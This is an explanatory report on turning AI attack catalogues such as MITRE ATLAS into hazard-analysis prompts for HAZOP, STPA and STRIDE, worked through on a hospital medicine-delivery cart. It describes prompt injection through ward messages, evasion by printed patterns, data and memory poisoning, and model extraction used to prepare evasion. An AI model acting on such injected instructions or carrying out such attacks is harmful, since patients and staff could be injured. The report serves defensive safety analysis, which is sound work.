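MITRE's *Denial of AI Service* covers overloading a system with a flood of requests or with inputs crafted so that each needs a lot of useless computation. A limit on messages per minute would stop the flood but not one enormous message. If the cart's camera model runs on the same computer as the dispatcher, an overload could delay detections as well as routes, and the entry would lead to H1 too. The analyst would learn whether they share a computer from the architecture diagram in step four.

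*SoK*, a review of attacks on robots that run on foundation models, has a useful set of fields for the log. It classifies each attack by target component, life-cycle stage, mechanism, the attacker's access to the system and the reported effect. It also covers how hard the attack is to notice, which matters on a ward because staff can't correct a problem they haven't seen. An analyst could use these fields as they are and add the hazard, the operating conditions and the reason for any exclusion.

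### Keeping the steps that only prepare an attack

MITRE's *Extract AI Model* lists two motives for model extraction: to avoid paying for each query and to steal intellectual property. For the cart, the forward pass stops at step three because the camera model keeps working correctly while someone copies it. An analyst could reasonably write "no hazard" for this entry.

Dropping extraction from the log would be a mistake. Another ATLAS entry, Train Proxy via Replication, describes almost the same activity, but there MITRE adds that the attacker can use the copied model to prepare data for evasion. Whether extraction stays in the log could therefore depend on which of the two entries the analyst reads.

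Researchers have carried out the whole sequence, from copying a model to attacking the original. In an ATLAS case study that PromptRiskDB reproduces, they built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used it to write malicious emails that got past the real one. In another, they copied machine translation systems and found inputs that also worked on the live Google Translate and Systran websites, changing chosen words and dropping sentences from the translations. AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, files the Proofpoint case under "Adversarial Example", the last step, so an analyst browsing by category for model theft could miss it.

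The log therefore needs a third outcome besides "leads to a hazard" and "excluded". For extraction, the row might look like this:

| Field | Content for the cart |
|---|---|
| Entry | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) |
| Outcome | Enabling step |
| Enables | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) |
| Hazard | None directly; H1 through evasion |
| What it changes | The attacker can test patterns on a copy, out of sight of the hospital |
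| Review when | Someone changes or closes the evasion row, or the cart starts to expose more of the model's output |

The row has no severity of its own, since any injury would come from the evasion. The link also stops the team from overrating controls on extraction. Limiting queries slows copying, but an attacker can practise on a public pre-trained model instead, which ATLAS lists as a separate technique. In the tests on commercial vehicles, attacks developed on such public models mostly failed, so a close copy might be much more useful to an attacker, though the researchers did not test one. MITRE warns that attackers can do some of this preparation offline, where it is difficult to mitigate, which is a strong reason to keep the cart's bumper switch whatever limits the manufacturer puts on queries.

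### The reverse pass

When an analyst works from catalogue entries to hazards, the results depend heavily on how the catalogue is worded. Liew and colleagues raise the related objection that security analysts who start from threats may set priorities that don't match the system's purpose. Repeating the analysis starting from the hazards corrects for some of this.

For each hazard, the analyst first lists the component failures that could produce it, without considering attackers, and then looks for catalogue entries that could cause each failure. Guidewords can help a HAZOP or STPA team generate these failures. For H3, the list might include a slow dispatcher, a route to the wrong floor, and a cart that keeps stopping for people who aren't there. The slow dispatcher points to denial of service, the wrong route to prompt injection, and the stopping cart to evasion, which an analyst might otherwise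 have linked only to H1.

Some failures won't match any entry. For example, a pharmacist could load the wrong drawer, or a visitor could steal a nurse's badge. The first is an accident and the second is ordinary crime, so an AI attack catalogue is unlikely to help with either. The analyst should leave the failure in the log and record "no entry found" with the catalogue's version. They shouldn't write "no threat", because an unsuccessful search doesn't show that.

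After both passes, the cart's entries and hazards look like this:

| Entry | H1: too close to a person | H2: wrong medicine or person at an open drawer | H3: medicine too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Yes, by hiding a person | No route found | Yes, by creating false people |
| Prompt injection | No route found | Yes | Yes, by changing the route |
| Denial of service | Only if the camera model shares the dispatcher's computer | No route found | Yes |
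| Model extraction | Through evasion | No route found | Through evasion |

Catalogue entries and hazards have a many-to-many relation, meaning an entry can be paired with several hazards and a hazard with several entries. A spreadsheet with one "hazard" cell per entry will either lose some of these pairs or need duplicate rows, which can cause double counting.

The analyst can store two smaller relations, one from entries to component failures and one from failures to hazards. Liew and colleagues go further and link eight matrices, which connect signals, components, hazards, requirements and measures. When the manufacturer adds a second camera to the cart, the analyst can update the links from failures to hazards and keep most of the catalogue work. But joining the two relations produces some false pairs. For example, a pattern might hide a person for half a second, while the cart might only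 get too close if it misses the person for three seconds. Both links are correct, but the attack doesn't cause the hazard. The analyst still has to check each joined pair against the operating conditions.

### Automating the forward pass

All this takes time, and several groups have tried to automate parts of it. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for medical devices that contain machine-learning models. The tool looks for ways to feed false data to the model while the device is in use, for example by tampering with the glucose readings that an app uses to recommend an insulin dose. It follows STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security.

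The analyst supplies the control structure, a description of the device and the model's known weaknesses. SAMD then works in three stages:

1. It searches the device's documents for technologies such as Bluetooth, operating systems and software libraries.
2. For each technology, it retrieves up to ten of the most recent records from the CVE database, a public list of flaws in particular products. A language model keeps those that could let an attacker change the device's data.
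3. A language model writes an attack scenario for each remaining flaw, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

In one scenario, an attacker exploits a flaw in an image viewer connected to IDx-DR, a device that examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. The attacker alters the exposure settings, so the model misjudges how severe the disease is and the patient gets the wrong treatment. This scenario covers most of the forward pass, from the interface to the harm.

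Hallajiyan and colleagues evaluated SAMD on five devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. SAMD found all 30 technologies named in the public documents. It retrieved 165 flaws and kept 57, of which the researchers confirmed 36 by hand, a precision of 63.2%. They also checked 22 of the 108 flaws that SAMD rejected and found none that were relevant. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if a dozen of the 108 had been relevant, a random sample of 22 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty.

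The 95.3% accuracy reported for the scenarios is the average of five device scores, four of which were 100%. The fifth device, IDx-DR, scored 76.5% and had almost half of the scenarios, so the accuracy counted by scenario is lower, at about 32 of 36, or 89%. Two other language models marked the scenarios, which covered only flaws that people had already confirmed. A manufacturer who ran the tool without that human check would also get scenarios for the 21 false alarms, so perhaps 32 of 57 would be sound.

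SAMD took just over three minutes on IDx-DR, and Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that a person would need five and a half hours. Even with an hour or two of checking, that would save more than three hours. The limit of ten recent records is more worrying, because hospitals often run old software with old flaws. The analyst also has to define the losses, hazards and control actions, and Hallajiyan and colleagues still recommend a final human review.

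### Measuring coverage

Managers will want to know how much of the mapping is finished. Two ratios answer that, one for each pass:

- **Entry coverage** = applicable entries disposed of ÷ all applicable entries
- **Hazard coverage** = hazards examined for malicious causes ÷ all hazards in the log

An analyst has dealt with an entry once they have linked it to a hazard, recorded it as an enabling step, or explained why it leads to no hazard. Suppose the cart's analyst screens 150 entries and excludes 60. Of the 90 that apply, the analyst has so far linked 30 to hazards, recorded 36 as enabling steps and explained why 6 lead to no hazard. Entry coverage is therefore 72 ÷ 90, or 80%. If the analyst has dealt with H1 and H2 but not H3 in the reverse pass, hazard coverage is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%.

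The first ratio is easy to manipulate. If the analyst marks the 18 unfinished entries as "not applicable", coverage rises to 72 ÷ 72, or 100%, without any more analysis. Anyone who reports the ratio should also report the number of excluded entries and let a second person check a sample of them.

Even accurate figures of 100% would not show that the analysis is complete, because the catalogue may lack an important attack. *Securing AI Systems* lists five attacks that were missing from ATLAS in 2025, including Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. Such an attack could damage the cart's camera model, but an analyst could have disposed of every ATLAS entry at the time without considering it. Hazard coverage has the same weakness, because it omits any hazard that isn't in the log. It also counts a hazard as examined whether the team spent five minutes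 on it or a week.

### Why the number of techniques says little about danger

The number of entries beside a hazard is also a poor measure of risk. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary computer crime. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It maps 13,873 observations of these users' actions to 482 different techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, across all 14 tactics.

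Anthropic also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the AI model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The correlation between this score and the number of techniques was only 0.27, so the count explains about 7% of the variation in the scores. The count also varied little with skill. Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports averages of about 16 techniques for the least skilled users and 20 for the most skilled.

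The most dangerous case was an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 techniques and scored 100, while several low-risk users used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software the group had built around the model, which let it carry out many stages of an attack with little human help. The choice of techniques also mattered more than the number. The 54 users who used the model to help them move from one computer to another inside a victim's network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 across all users.

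Anthropic devised the risk score itself, and it measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack would succeed or injure anyone. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to map, so the sample may not represent attackers in general. Even so, counts probably wouldn't work better for the cart, because one evasion attack involving a patient on crutches could do more harm than ten ways of delaying a vitamin delivery.

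The study also shows that a catalogue can cover every observation and still be incomplete. All 13,873 observations fitted a category in ATT&CK, yet the catalogue had no identifier for an AI system that runs an attack by itself, which was what set GTG-1002 apart. The perfect fit is weak evidence of completeness because the researchers began by extracting techniques from summaries of each account, which left out behaviour that wasn't a technique. A hazard analyst who reads an incident report with a catalogue open could easily leave out the same kind of behaviour.

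## How can catalogue entries become guidewords for HAZOP and STPA?

A workshop doesn't have time to follow catalogue entries through a system one by one, as a single analyst can. CAPEC, a MITRE catalogue of attack patterns, has more than 500 entries, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026). A HAZOP team that spent five minutes on each would need over 40 hours of meetings. Much of that time would be wasted, because many entries have the same effect on the system. The team can instead turn groups of entries into a few short prompts and apply them to the design as it would the guidewords "no" or "late".

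### Reducing an entry to a deviation

An analyst turns an entry into a prompt by noting which flow the attacker affects and how that flow then differs from the design intent. The analyst leaves out the attacker's tools, skills and motives.

The catalogues have many separate entries for poisoning, but in every case the cart's manufacturer ends up with training data that differs from what it meant to use. Two prompts cover nearly all of these entries: "as well as" for data that someone added, and "other than" for data that someone changed.

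The analyst should keep the entries' identifiers next to the prompt, because the team will need the details when it discusses causes and controls. For example, records of where data came from might expose a tainted download but not a dishonest labeller at a trusted supplier.

The choice of guideword is sometimes arbitrary. If someone removes the "person" labels from wheelchair users, the team could file this under "other than" or, since some of the labels are missing, under "part of". Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, concede that choosing guidewords is subjective and that experts may reach the same cause using different guidewords. The ambiguity does little harm as long as one of the guidewords leads the team to the missing labels.

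### Prompts for the cart

| Flow or property | Guideword | Question for the team | Attack | Cause without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | As well as | Could the training set contain images that nobody meant to include? | Poisoning through a public dataset | Someone leaves test images in the folder |
| Training data | Other than | Could a label be wrong for its image? | Poisoning by a labeller | A tired labeller |
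| Camera images | Other than | Could the camera see something that the model didn't learn to interpret? | Evasion by a printed pattern | Glare, or a striped cardigan |
| Source of an instruction | Other than | Could the dispatcher act on an instruction from someone with no right to give it? | Prompt injection | A nurse pastes in an old message that contains a delivery order |
| Ward messages | Late | Could a message wait too long for an answer? | Denial of service | A busy shift |

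Each question describes a deviation without mentioning an attacker, so the team can enter accidents and attacks as causes in the same row.

The evasion prompt needs careful wording because the camera records the scene accurately even when a pattern printed on a person's coat fools the model. A team that took "other than" to mean "the picture is false" would find nothing wrong. The team would see a deviation only if the design description states that images should resemble the model's training images.

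*Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) concludes that HAZOP needs modification before it can be used on vehicles, because the standard has no guidewords for an automated vehicle's specific tasks. The cart example suggests that a fuller statement of intent can sometimes make a new guideword unnecessary.

For prompt injection, the team has to apply guidewords to the source of an instruction as well as its content. Teams more often apply them to what a flow carries, which might miss a malicious ward message that is complete, well formed and on time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that language models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. The dispatcher might therefore follow text from anybody, even if the cart's design specifies that only nurses instruct it. Existing defences reduce this risk but don't remove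 it.

The wording "someone with no right to give it" is deliberately broad. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes two tests that plant text in records an AI agent has to read. In one, the text requests an action unrelated to the agent's task. In the other, it contradicts a requirement the user set, for example by redirecting a payment. On the ward, the visitor's line about drawer three is like the first, and a porter's note that moves a delivery from bed 4 to bed 14 could be an example of the second. The note looks like ordinary ward business, so a team picturing a hacker might never consider it.

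### Attacks that cause no deviation

Qi and colleagues point out that HAZOP assumes a problem can arise only when something deviates from the design intent. Attacks on confidentiality often break this assumption. Someone who copies ward messages in transit leaves every message complete, correct and on time. Model extraction doesn't change the camera model's output either. The guideword "more" might prompt the team to consider an unusual number of queries, but a patient attacker could spread them over months.

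One remedy is to add a guideword. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) lists ten that other researchers proposed for embedded systems: disclosure, disconnected, delay, deletion, stopping, denial, trigger, insertion, reset and manipulation. "Disclosure" fills the gap directly. The team could instead apply "as well as" to the recipient of a flow, giving "a stranger as well as the dispatcher receives the message". Either option adds one prompt per flow, and on the cart most of the answers would be enabling steps.

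Researchers disagree over whether STPA has the same gap. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, cite earlier research which found that STPA-Sec can't cover confidentiality, but their case study suggests that this is too strong. They analysed a system that lets drivers lock and unlock a car by phone over Bluetooth, and started by listing leaks of sensitive information among the losses to prevent. Their STPA-Sec analysis found an insecure control action in which the door controller exposes its identifier and a key while registering with a server. Whether STPA-Sec covers confidentiality therefore seems to depend on which losses the team chooses at the start.

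### Attacks as causes or as guidewords

A HAZOP team can keep the existing guidewords and enter attacks in the causes column, or it can add guidewords that refer to attackers, and researchers have tried both approaches.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, took the first approach with a self-driving golf cart intended as a taxi on private land. The University of York programme that helped to fund the project publishes the method as guidance in Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher's *Impact of security on safety*. The guidance describes adding security guidewords, but for the golf cart the researchers used a standard set and included malicious acts among the possible causes. They concentrated on three interfaces that involved machine learning and assumed a sophisticated, expert attacker, since anyone could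 buy such a vehicle and practise on it.

They published one row as an example:

| Field | Content for the golf cart |
|---|---|
| Guideword | No action, applied to the flow of data |
| Deviation | No image from the camera |
| Causes | Hardware failure; lens tampering |
| Hazard | Spurious safety stopping |
| Existing mitigations | Cross-check against a laser distance sensor; checks before each test |
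| Recommendations | Diagnostics for a dead camera feed and for poor image quality |

Both recommended diagnostics would help whether the camera failed or someone covered the lens. The hazard was also realistic. In separate tests on rollers, the golf cart sometimes registered an object at a safe distance as too close and issued a brake command. One such command was enough to stop it completely.

Bloomfield and colleagues found that attacks on the machine-learning components were credible if an attacker could alter the components' inputs or outputs. They also identified alarms and monitoring that the designers could add. They don't report how many causes the security specialists contributed or what an ordinary HAZOP would have missed. Lens tampering is also much easier to think of than a printed pattern.

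Qi, Conmy and colleagues took the second approach in HILLS, a HAZOP in three layers. The top layer covers the whole system, the middle layer covers the machine-learning life cycle from data collection to deployment, and the bottom layer covers the inside of the model. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. For the lower two layers they introduced the guidewords "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" and "perturbed", the last of which means that an external attacker has altered the data.

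The life-cycle layer is the most useful addition for a team working from a threat catalogue. A HAZOP of the running vehicle alone includes no flow of training data, so the team has nothing to apply a poisoning prompt to. In the life-cycle layer, Qi and colleagues found poisoning at data collection, and evasion and backdoors at deployment. The lowest layer produced causes such as an unsuitable setting for how the model scans an image. A designer may need to know about these causes, but they are only distantly linked to a collision. Qi and colleagues accept that a team can skip the lowest layer if it has already found and mitigated the hazards in the higher layers.

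A drawback of "perturbed" is that it builds the cause into the guideword. The published tables list accidental mislabelling under "wrong label", with a sanity check on the labels as one control. Poisoning has its own row, marked "attacked", with a check on the data's origin. Someone who read only the poisoning row wouldn't learn that the sanity check might also catch malicious labels.

The arrangement used for the golf cart therefore seems better for the cart, provided that somebody brings a list of attacks to the meeting. However, "Perturbed" forces the team to consider an attacker at each flow, which a causes column doesn't. Neither group compared its method with the alternative, so the choice rests on this kind of reasoning.

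### The cost of extra guidewords

Suppose the cart's design has 12 flows, from training data to the drawers' status reports, and the team uses seven guidewords. These could be the basic seven with "late" in place of "reverse", which rarely makes sense for data. The table compares three sets of guidewords, allowing five minutes per prompt.

| Guidewords | Calculation | Prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
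| Seven ordinary guidewords | 12 × 7 | 84 | 7 hours |
| The same seven, plus the ten security guidewords | 12 × 17 | 204 | 17 hours |
| The same seven, plus "disclosure" for each flow and "other than" for each flow's source | 12 × 7 + 12 + 12 | 108 | 9 hours |

The real times would be shorter because the team can dismiss senseless pairings in seconds, but it still has to read each one. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) warns that the number of deviations can explode and results become questionable when a study uses too many or too few guidewords. It adds that no systematic method exists for adapting guidewords to a new field, so the outcome depends on the expertise of whoever sets up the study.

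Most of the ten security guidewords overlap with the ordinary ones. "Delay" repeats "late", "deletion" is a form of "no", "insertion" resembles "as well as", and "manipulation" resembles "other than". The overlap may help, since "manipulation" could start a discussion that "other than" would not. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* reports that the ten helped researchers find a security flaw in airbag devices. But ten extra hours is a long time to work through near-synonyms, and a tired team might do worse on the more important prompts.

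### Loss scenarios in STPA

In STPA, the team can leave the catalogue closed until it writes loss scenarios. It then uses the extra prompts only for commands that can lead to a hazard. Four prompts cover many of the entries:

| Where the flaw lies | Question for the team | Example on the cart | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| False feedback | Could someone make a report to the controller untrue? | The camera model reports an empty corridor, and the drive controller doesn't brake | Evasion |
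| Corrupted process model | Could someone put false information into what the controller has stored? | The dispatcher's memory contains the wrong bed for a patient, and it unlocks the drawer there | Poisoning of an agent's memory |
| Altered control algorithm | Could someone change how the controller decides? | After tainted training, the dispatcher unlocks a drawer whenever a message contains a certain phrase | Poisoning of the language model |
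| Unauthorised controller | Could someone else give the command, or get the controller to give it? | A visitor's line in a ward message leads to an unlock command | Prompt injection |

The last three examples explain the same unsafe control action, in which the dispatcher unlocks a drawer in front of the wrong person, but they need different fixes. Checking who may give instructions would help against the visitor but not against false information already in the dispatcher's memory.

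Yu and colleagues found similar scenarios for the phone key. An attacker could tamper with the controller's algorithm so that it takes longer to compute, or show the driver a false vehicle state so that the driver sends the wrong command. In the second example, the driver is also a controller. On the ward, a false "delivered" message could stop a nurse from looking for a missing medicine.

The four prompts don't cover overloaded computers. Yu and colleagues also tried a version of STPA that follows data flows, with prompts for a function's inputs, how other functions call it, its computing resources and its links. This version covered every scenario from their STPA-Sec analysis and added others, including one in which an attacker uses up computing resources so that the key responds too late. They did both analyses themselves, which they admit might have influenced the results. Still, a prompt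 about computing resources makes sense for the cart, because the dispatcher and the camera model may share a computer.

An attack's row in the table depends on how the analyst draws the control diagram. The cart's diagram shows the camera model as a sensor, so poisoning it produces false feedback. If the analyst drew it as a controller that decides when to brake, poisoning it would alter a control algorithm. The hazard is H1 in both cases, so the choice of row matters little.

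Whether the diagram includes training at all matters much more. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. An analyst who followed the other 29 would leave the labelling company out of the diagram, and so would have nowhere to attach an attack on the labels.

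To fix this, the researchers devised DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for each stage of development and for the layers inside the model. They tried it on an emergency braking system that learns from rewards, with an existing STPA of emergency braking as the baseline. Using the development loops, they identified unsafe actions by the developers, such as writing a reward function that leaves out a secondary goal. A braking model trained with that function could then behave badly on the road.

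DeepSTPA also includes "perturbed" as a subtype of unsafe control action, but none of the five unsafe control actions in the published braking example is an attack. The example is therefore better evidence for including development in the diagram than for using "perturbed" as a prompt.

The comparison with ordinary STPA is also weak, because Qi and colleagues rated both methods themselves and did not report how many hazards each one found or how many hours it took. They rated hazard identification as partial for STPA and comprehensive for DeepSTPA, and time and difficulty as low for STPA and high for DeepSTPA. The cart's manufacturer could get much of the benefit by adding the training loop to its diagram but not the layers.

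### Do threat prompts narrow a team's thinking?

A team working through a list of known attacks could stop thinking once it reaches the end. Yu and colleagues raise a related objection to starting from threats, because new ones appear faster than analysts can detect them, whereas removing a weakness also protects against unknown attacks. But engineers who have never heard of adversarial patterns may not notice that their system is vulnerable to them.

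The most relevant evidence comes from a wargame at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, described in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026). The fictional target was a swarm of drones guarding a military base, with an AI agent and a vision model under one human operator. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences, while a red team with only an outsider's knowledge of the system used a modified version to design attacks.

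Both teams listed the same four losses and mostly the same hazards, though the blue team missed the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable. The red team devised 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and ten were at least partly successful. These results come from an exercise, and someone would still have to test one of the attacks in practice, a printed patch meant to hide intruders from the vision model.

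The wargame shows that a team can follow a structured method and still miss about half of what a determined opponent thinks of. It can't show whether catalogue prompts would have helped, because no second blue team used them. The list of attacks gives some indication, though, since only about five of the 21 closely resemble entries in AI attack catalogues, among them prompt injection, memory poisoning and the printed patch. The others include wires too thin for the drones to detect, mirrors that confuse their laser sensors, and battery draining.

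One of the successful attacks required no interference with the AI. The drones automatically leave their route to investigate anything ambiguous, so the attackers create something ambiguous far from the real intrusion. The blue team had no defence against this. An AI attack catalogue would have given them little reason to think of this attack, but they might have found it by asking when the intended command "investigate" would be dangerous. Walsh and colleagues also cite earlier research from their institute, which found that testers of generative AI tend to attack the model rather than the whole system and neglect real-world harm. That fits the worry about narrowing, although the testers weren't running hazard workshops.

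The order of the prompts may matter more than whether the team uses them. The cart's team could first work through the ordinary guidewords and write down every cause it can think of, then use the threat prompts, and open the catalogue only at the end. That way the catalogue can't narrow the first list, but it can still add the printed pattern if nobody has mentioned it. None of these researchers tested this order, but the team could easily check it by noting which stage produced each cause. If the threat prompts add nothing over several sessions, the team can drop them and save the two hours.

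## How does looking up a catalogue compare with STRIDE and asset-based threat modelling?

Threat modelling means working out how an adversary could attack a system. A security team can start from a threat catalogue, but it is also common to start from a diagram of the system, as in STRIDE, or from a list of things to protect, as in asset-based modelling. Each starting point makes some threats easy to find and others easy to miss.

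### How STRIDE works

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999. The name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat, and *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls* matches each one to the security property it violates:

| Threat | Property violated | Example for the cart's camera model |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A stranger sends in labels from the labelling company's account |
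| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters the stored model |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (nobody can deny what they did) | A labeller denies removing the wheelchair labels |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider downloads the training images |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone overloads the cart's computer, and detections stop |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A visitor gains a technician's control over the camera software |

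In STRIDE, the analyst draws a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves between outside parties, processes and data stores. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) explains that the kind of element determines which of the six STRIDE threats apply. Spoofing and repudiation apply to outside parties. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores, and all six threats apply to processes. The threats work much like HAZOP guidewords, except that STRIDE already leaves out the pairings of threat and element that make no sense.

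For each remaining pairing, the analyst consults a threat tree, whose branches end in specific threats such as intercepting messages between two computers. The standard reference book has 12 of these trees. STRIDE therefore has its own small catalogue, but the analyst uses it only after drawing the diagram.

### STRIDE-AI: from assets to failures to threats

Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, adapt the method to machine learning and call the result STRIDE-AI. They start from assets, such as data, models, tools and people. They then use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an old engineering method for finding the ways in which a part can fail. It has four steps:

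1. List the functions of each asset.
2. Write down what each function depends on, including the functions of other assets.
3. Identify the defects that could impair each function, with their causes and effects. These are the failure modes.
4. Map the failure modes to STRIDE threats.

The asset's owners do the first step, and security analysts join for the last one. For two of the cart's assets, the work might look like this:

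| | Training labels | Camera model |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Mark every person in every image | Report every person in the cart's path |
| Depends on | Clear instructions to the labelling company | Correct labels |
| Failure mode | Wheelchair users have no "person" label | The model doesn't report a wheelchair user |
| Causes | A tired labeller, or a dishonest one | Missing labels; glare |
| Effect | The model learns to ignore wheelchair users | The cart doesn't brake (H1) |
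| STRIDE threat | Tampering, if the labeller is dishonest | Tampering with the labels |

The second step connects the columns. The camera model depends on correct labels, so incorrect labels can cause it to fail, and the team can trace the effects of that failure to the cart's brakes.

STRIDE-AI suits safety work better than most security methods for two reasons. First, Mauri and Damiani include failure modes that come from the design as well as from an adversary, so a tired labeller's mistakes and a dishonest labeller's sabotage go in the same row. Second, their questions about effects cover the whole system and the end user as well as the asset, and one is directly about harm to users. They also suggest scoring a threat's severity at least as high as that of the failure it leads to. If failing to detect a wheelchair user could lead to a broken leg, the security team couldn't rate the labelling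 attack as minor just because the manufacturer would lose little money.

STRIDE-AI is weakest at the step from failures to threats. The team has to map one to the other manually and, as in a HAZOP, supply its own knowledge of attacks such as the printed pattern. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) criticises STRIDE-AI for the manual mapping and for being evaluated on only one use case, with no users. The paper introduces its own tool, but both criticisms seem fair.

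### ThreatFinderAI: a catalogue behind a diagram

Their tool, ThreatFinderAI, combines asset-based modelling with catalogue lookup. The user goes through seven steps:

1. Choose a key asset and the security property that matters most for it.
2. Draw the system with a set of 72 ready-made symbols, each of which stands for one type of AI asset.
3. Let the tool read the assets from the diagram.
4. Let the tool search for threats to those assets in ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange (a longer guide than OWASP's top-ten lists) or a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.
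5. Review the suggestions and keep the relevant ones.
6. Choose controls, which the tool suggests by asset type and life-cycle stage.
7. Estimate the remaining risk in money.

The fourth step works because von der Assen and colleagues converted each catalogue into a graph that links every threat to a category of asset and a stage of the life cycle. Each symbol in the diagram has the same kind of label, so when the cart's analyst adds the symbol for training data, the tool can retrieve the poisoning entries even if the analyst doesn't know the word "poisoning". The researchers also tell users to draw the collection of training data even if another company did it, so the cart's diagram would include the labelling company.

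But the match is only as precise as the categories. "Training data" covers both a public dataset and a labelling company, so the user has to work out which attacks are realistic for each. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) proposes a finer match. The analyst records what an adversary could become able to do to each asset, either directly or through components that come from elsewhere. The knowledge base lists what each attack requires of the assets, and software compares those requirements with the analyst's record. For the cart, a visitor can control what the camera sees but can't change the labels, so an attack that needs both wouldn't apply to a visitor acting alone.

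The first step of ThreatFinderAI, choosing an asset and a property to protect, matters because it determines which threats the tool highlights. In a case study, a law firm was considering using a language model to draft objection letters. The firm chose to protect the confidentiality of customer data. It was less concerned about errors, because an adviser would check each letter, and about breakdowns, because staff could still write letters by hand. The tool found ten assets and showed the four relevant to confidentiality. After the user excluded threats from the development stage, three threats remained.

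Nobody checks the cart's detections before it drives on, so the same choices would hide evasion and poisoning. "Integrity of the detections" would be a better first choice, but it might leave out a denial-of-service attack that delays medicine. A safety team could run the tool once for each hazard, each time selecting the property that the hazard depends on.

The last step is less useful for the cart. Experts give best-case and worst-case estimates of how often an incident will happen and what it will cost, and the tool simulates 100,000 outcomes. Von der Assen and colleagues admit that nobody can prove such estimates correct because data on AI risks are scarce. For the cart, experts would also have to put a price on injuries.

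### Three analyses of the camera model

A simple data-flow diagram for the camera model has 13 elements:

- two outside parties (people in the corridor and the labelling company)
- three processes (training, the camera model and the drive controller)
- two stores (the training set and the finished model)
- six flows between them

With STRIDE's rules, that gives 2 × 2 + 3 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 6 × 3 = 46 pairings to consider. The table compares what an analyst would probably find with each method.

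| | STRIDE | Asset-based modelling | Catalogue lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early question | Could someone tamper with the flow of detections to the drive controller? | How could the camera model fail to do its job? | Does Evade AI Model apply to the cart? |
| Finds first | Forged or blocked detections; a swapped model file | Missing labels; glare; unfamiliar postures | Printed patterns; poisoned public images; practice on a copied model |
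| Easily misses | Printed patterns | Attack methods that nobody on the team knows; assets missing from the list | Honest labelling mistakes; a loose camera cable |
| Where it tends to stop | A violated security property | A failed asset, or harm to a user if the team follows the effects | An attack on a model |

STRIDE has difficulty with printed patterns because they don't fit neatly into its categories. Someone who wears the pattern doesn't impersonate another person or alter anything in the system. An analyst who already knows the attack could call it tampering with the input, but the word "tampering" is unlikely to make anyone else think of a patterned coat. The catalogue describes the coat in detail, but it doesn't prompt the analyst to examine the flow between the camera model and the drive controller, where a forged "corridor empty" message would have the same result without any machine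 learning.

All three analyses can find the dishonest labeller, but they lead to different controls. A STRIDE analyst is likely to think of restricting access to the training set, but the labeller already has access. An asset-based analyst may think of checking the labels against a trusted sample.

The catalogue also includes model extraction, in which an attacker copies the model by collecting its answers, then practises evasion on the copy. STRIDE's "information disclosure" might make the analyst think of someone stealing the model file, and an asset list that includes the model would have a similar effect, but neither describes this way of copying it.

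None of the methods reliably reaches H1, so someone still has to trace each threat through the drive controller to the cart's movement, as in the forward pass. Anyone who works through this example already knows about the printed pattern, so the example can't show how often real teams would miss it, and experiments with participants are better evidence of that.

### How many threats do STRIDE users miss?

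Scandariato and colleagues asked 57 master's students, in 14 teams, to analyse an online publishing system for newspapers. Ten teams did so in the first two years of the study. In the third year, the other four analysed a version with login and access controls and drew much larger diagrams.

| Average per team | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the diagram | 14 | 47 |
| Person-hours | 25 | 74 |
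| Correct threats per hour of searching | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision (share of reported threats that were correct) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall (share of existing threats that the team found) | 0.36 | 0.31 |

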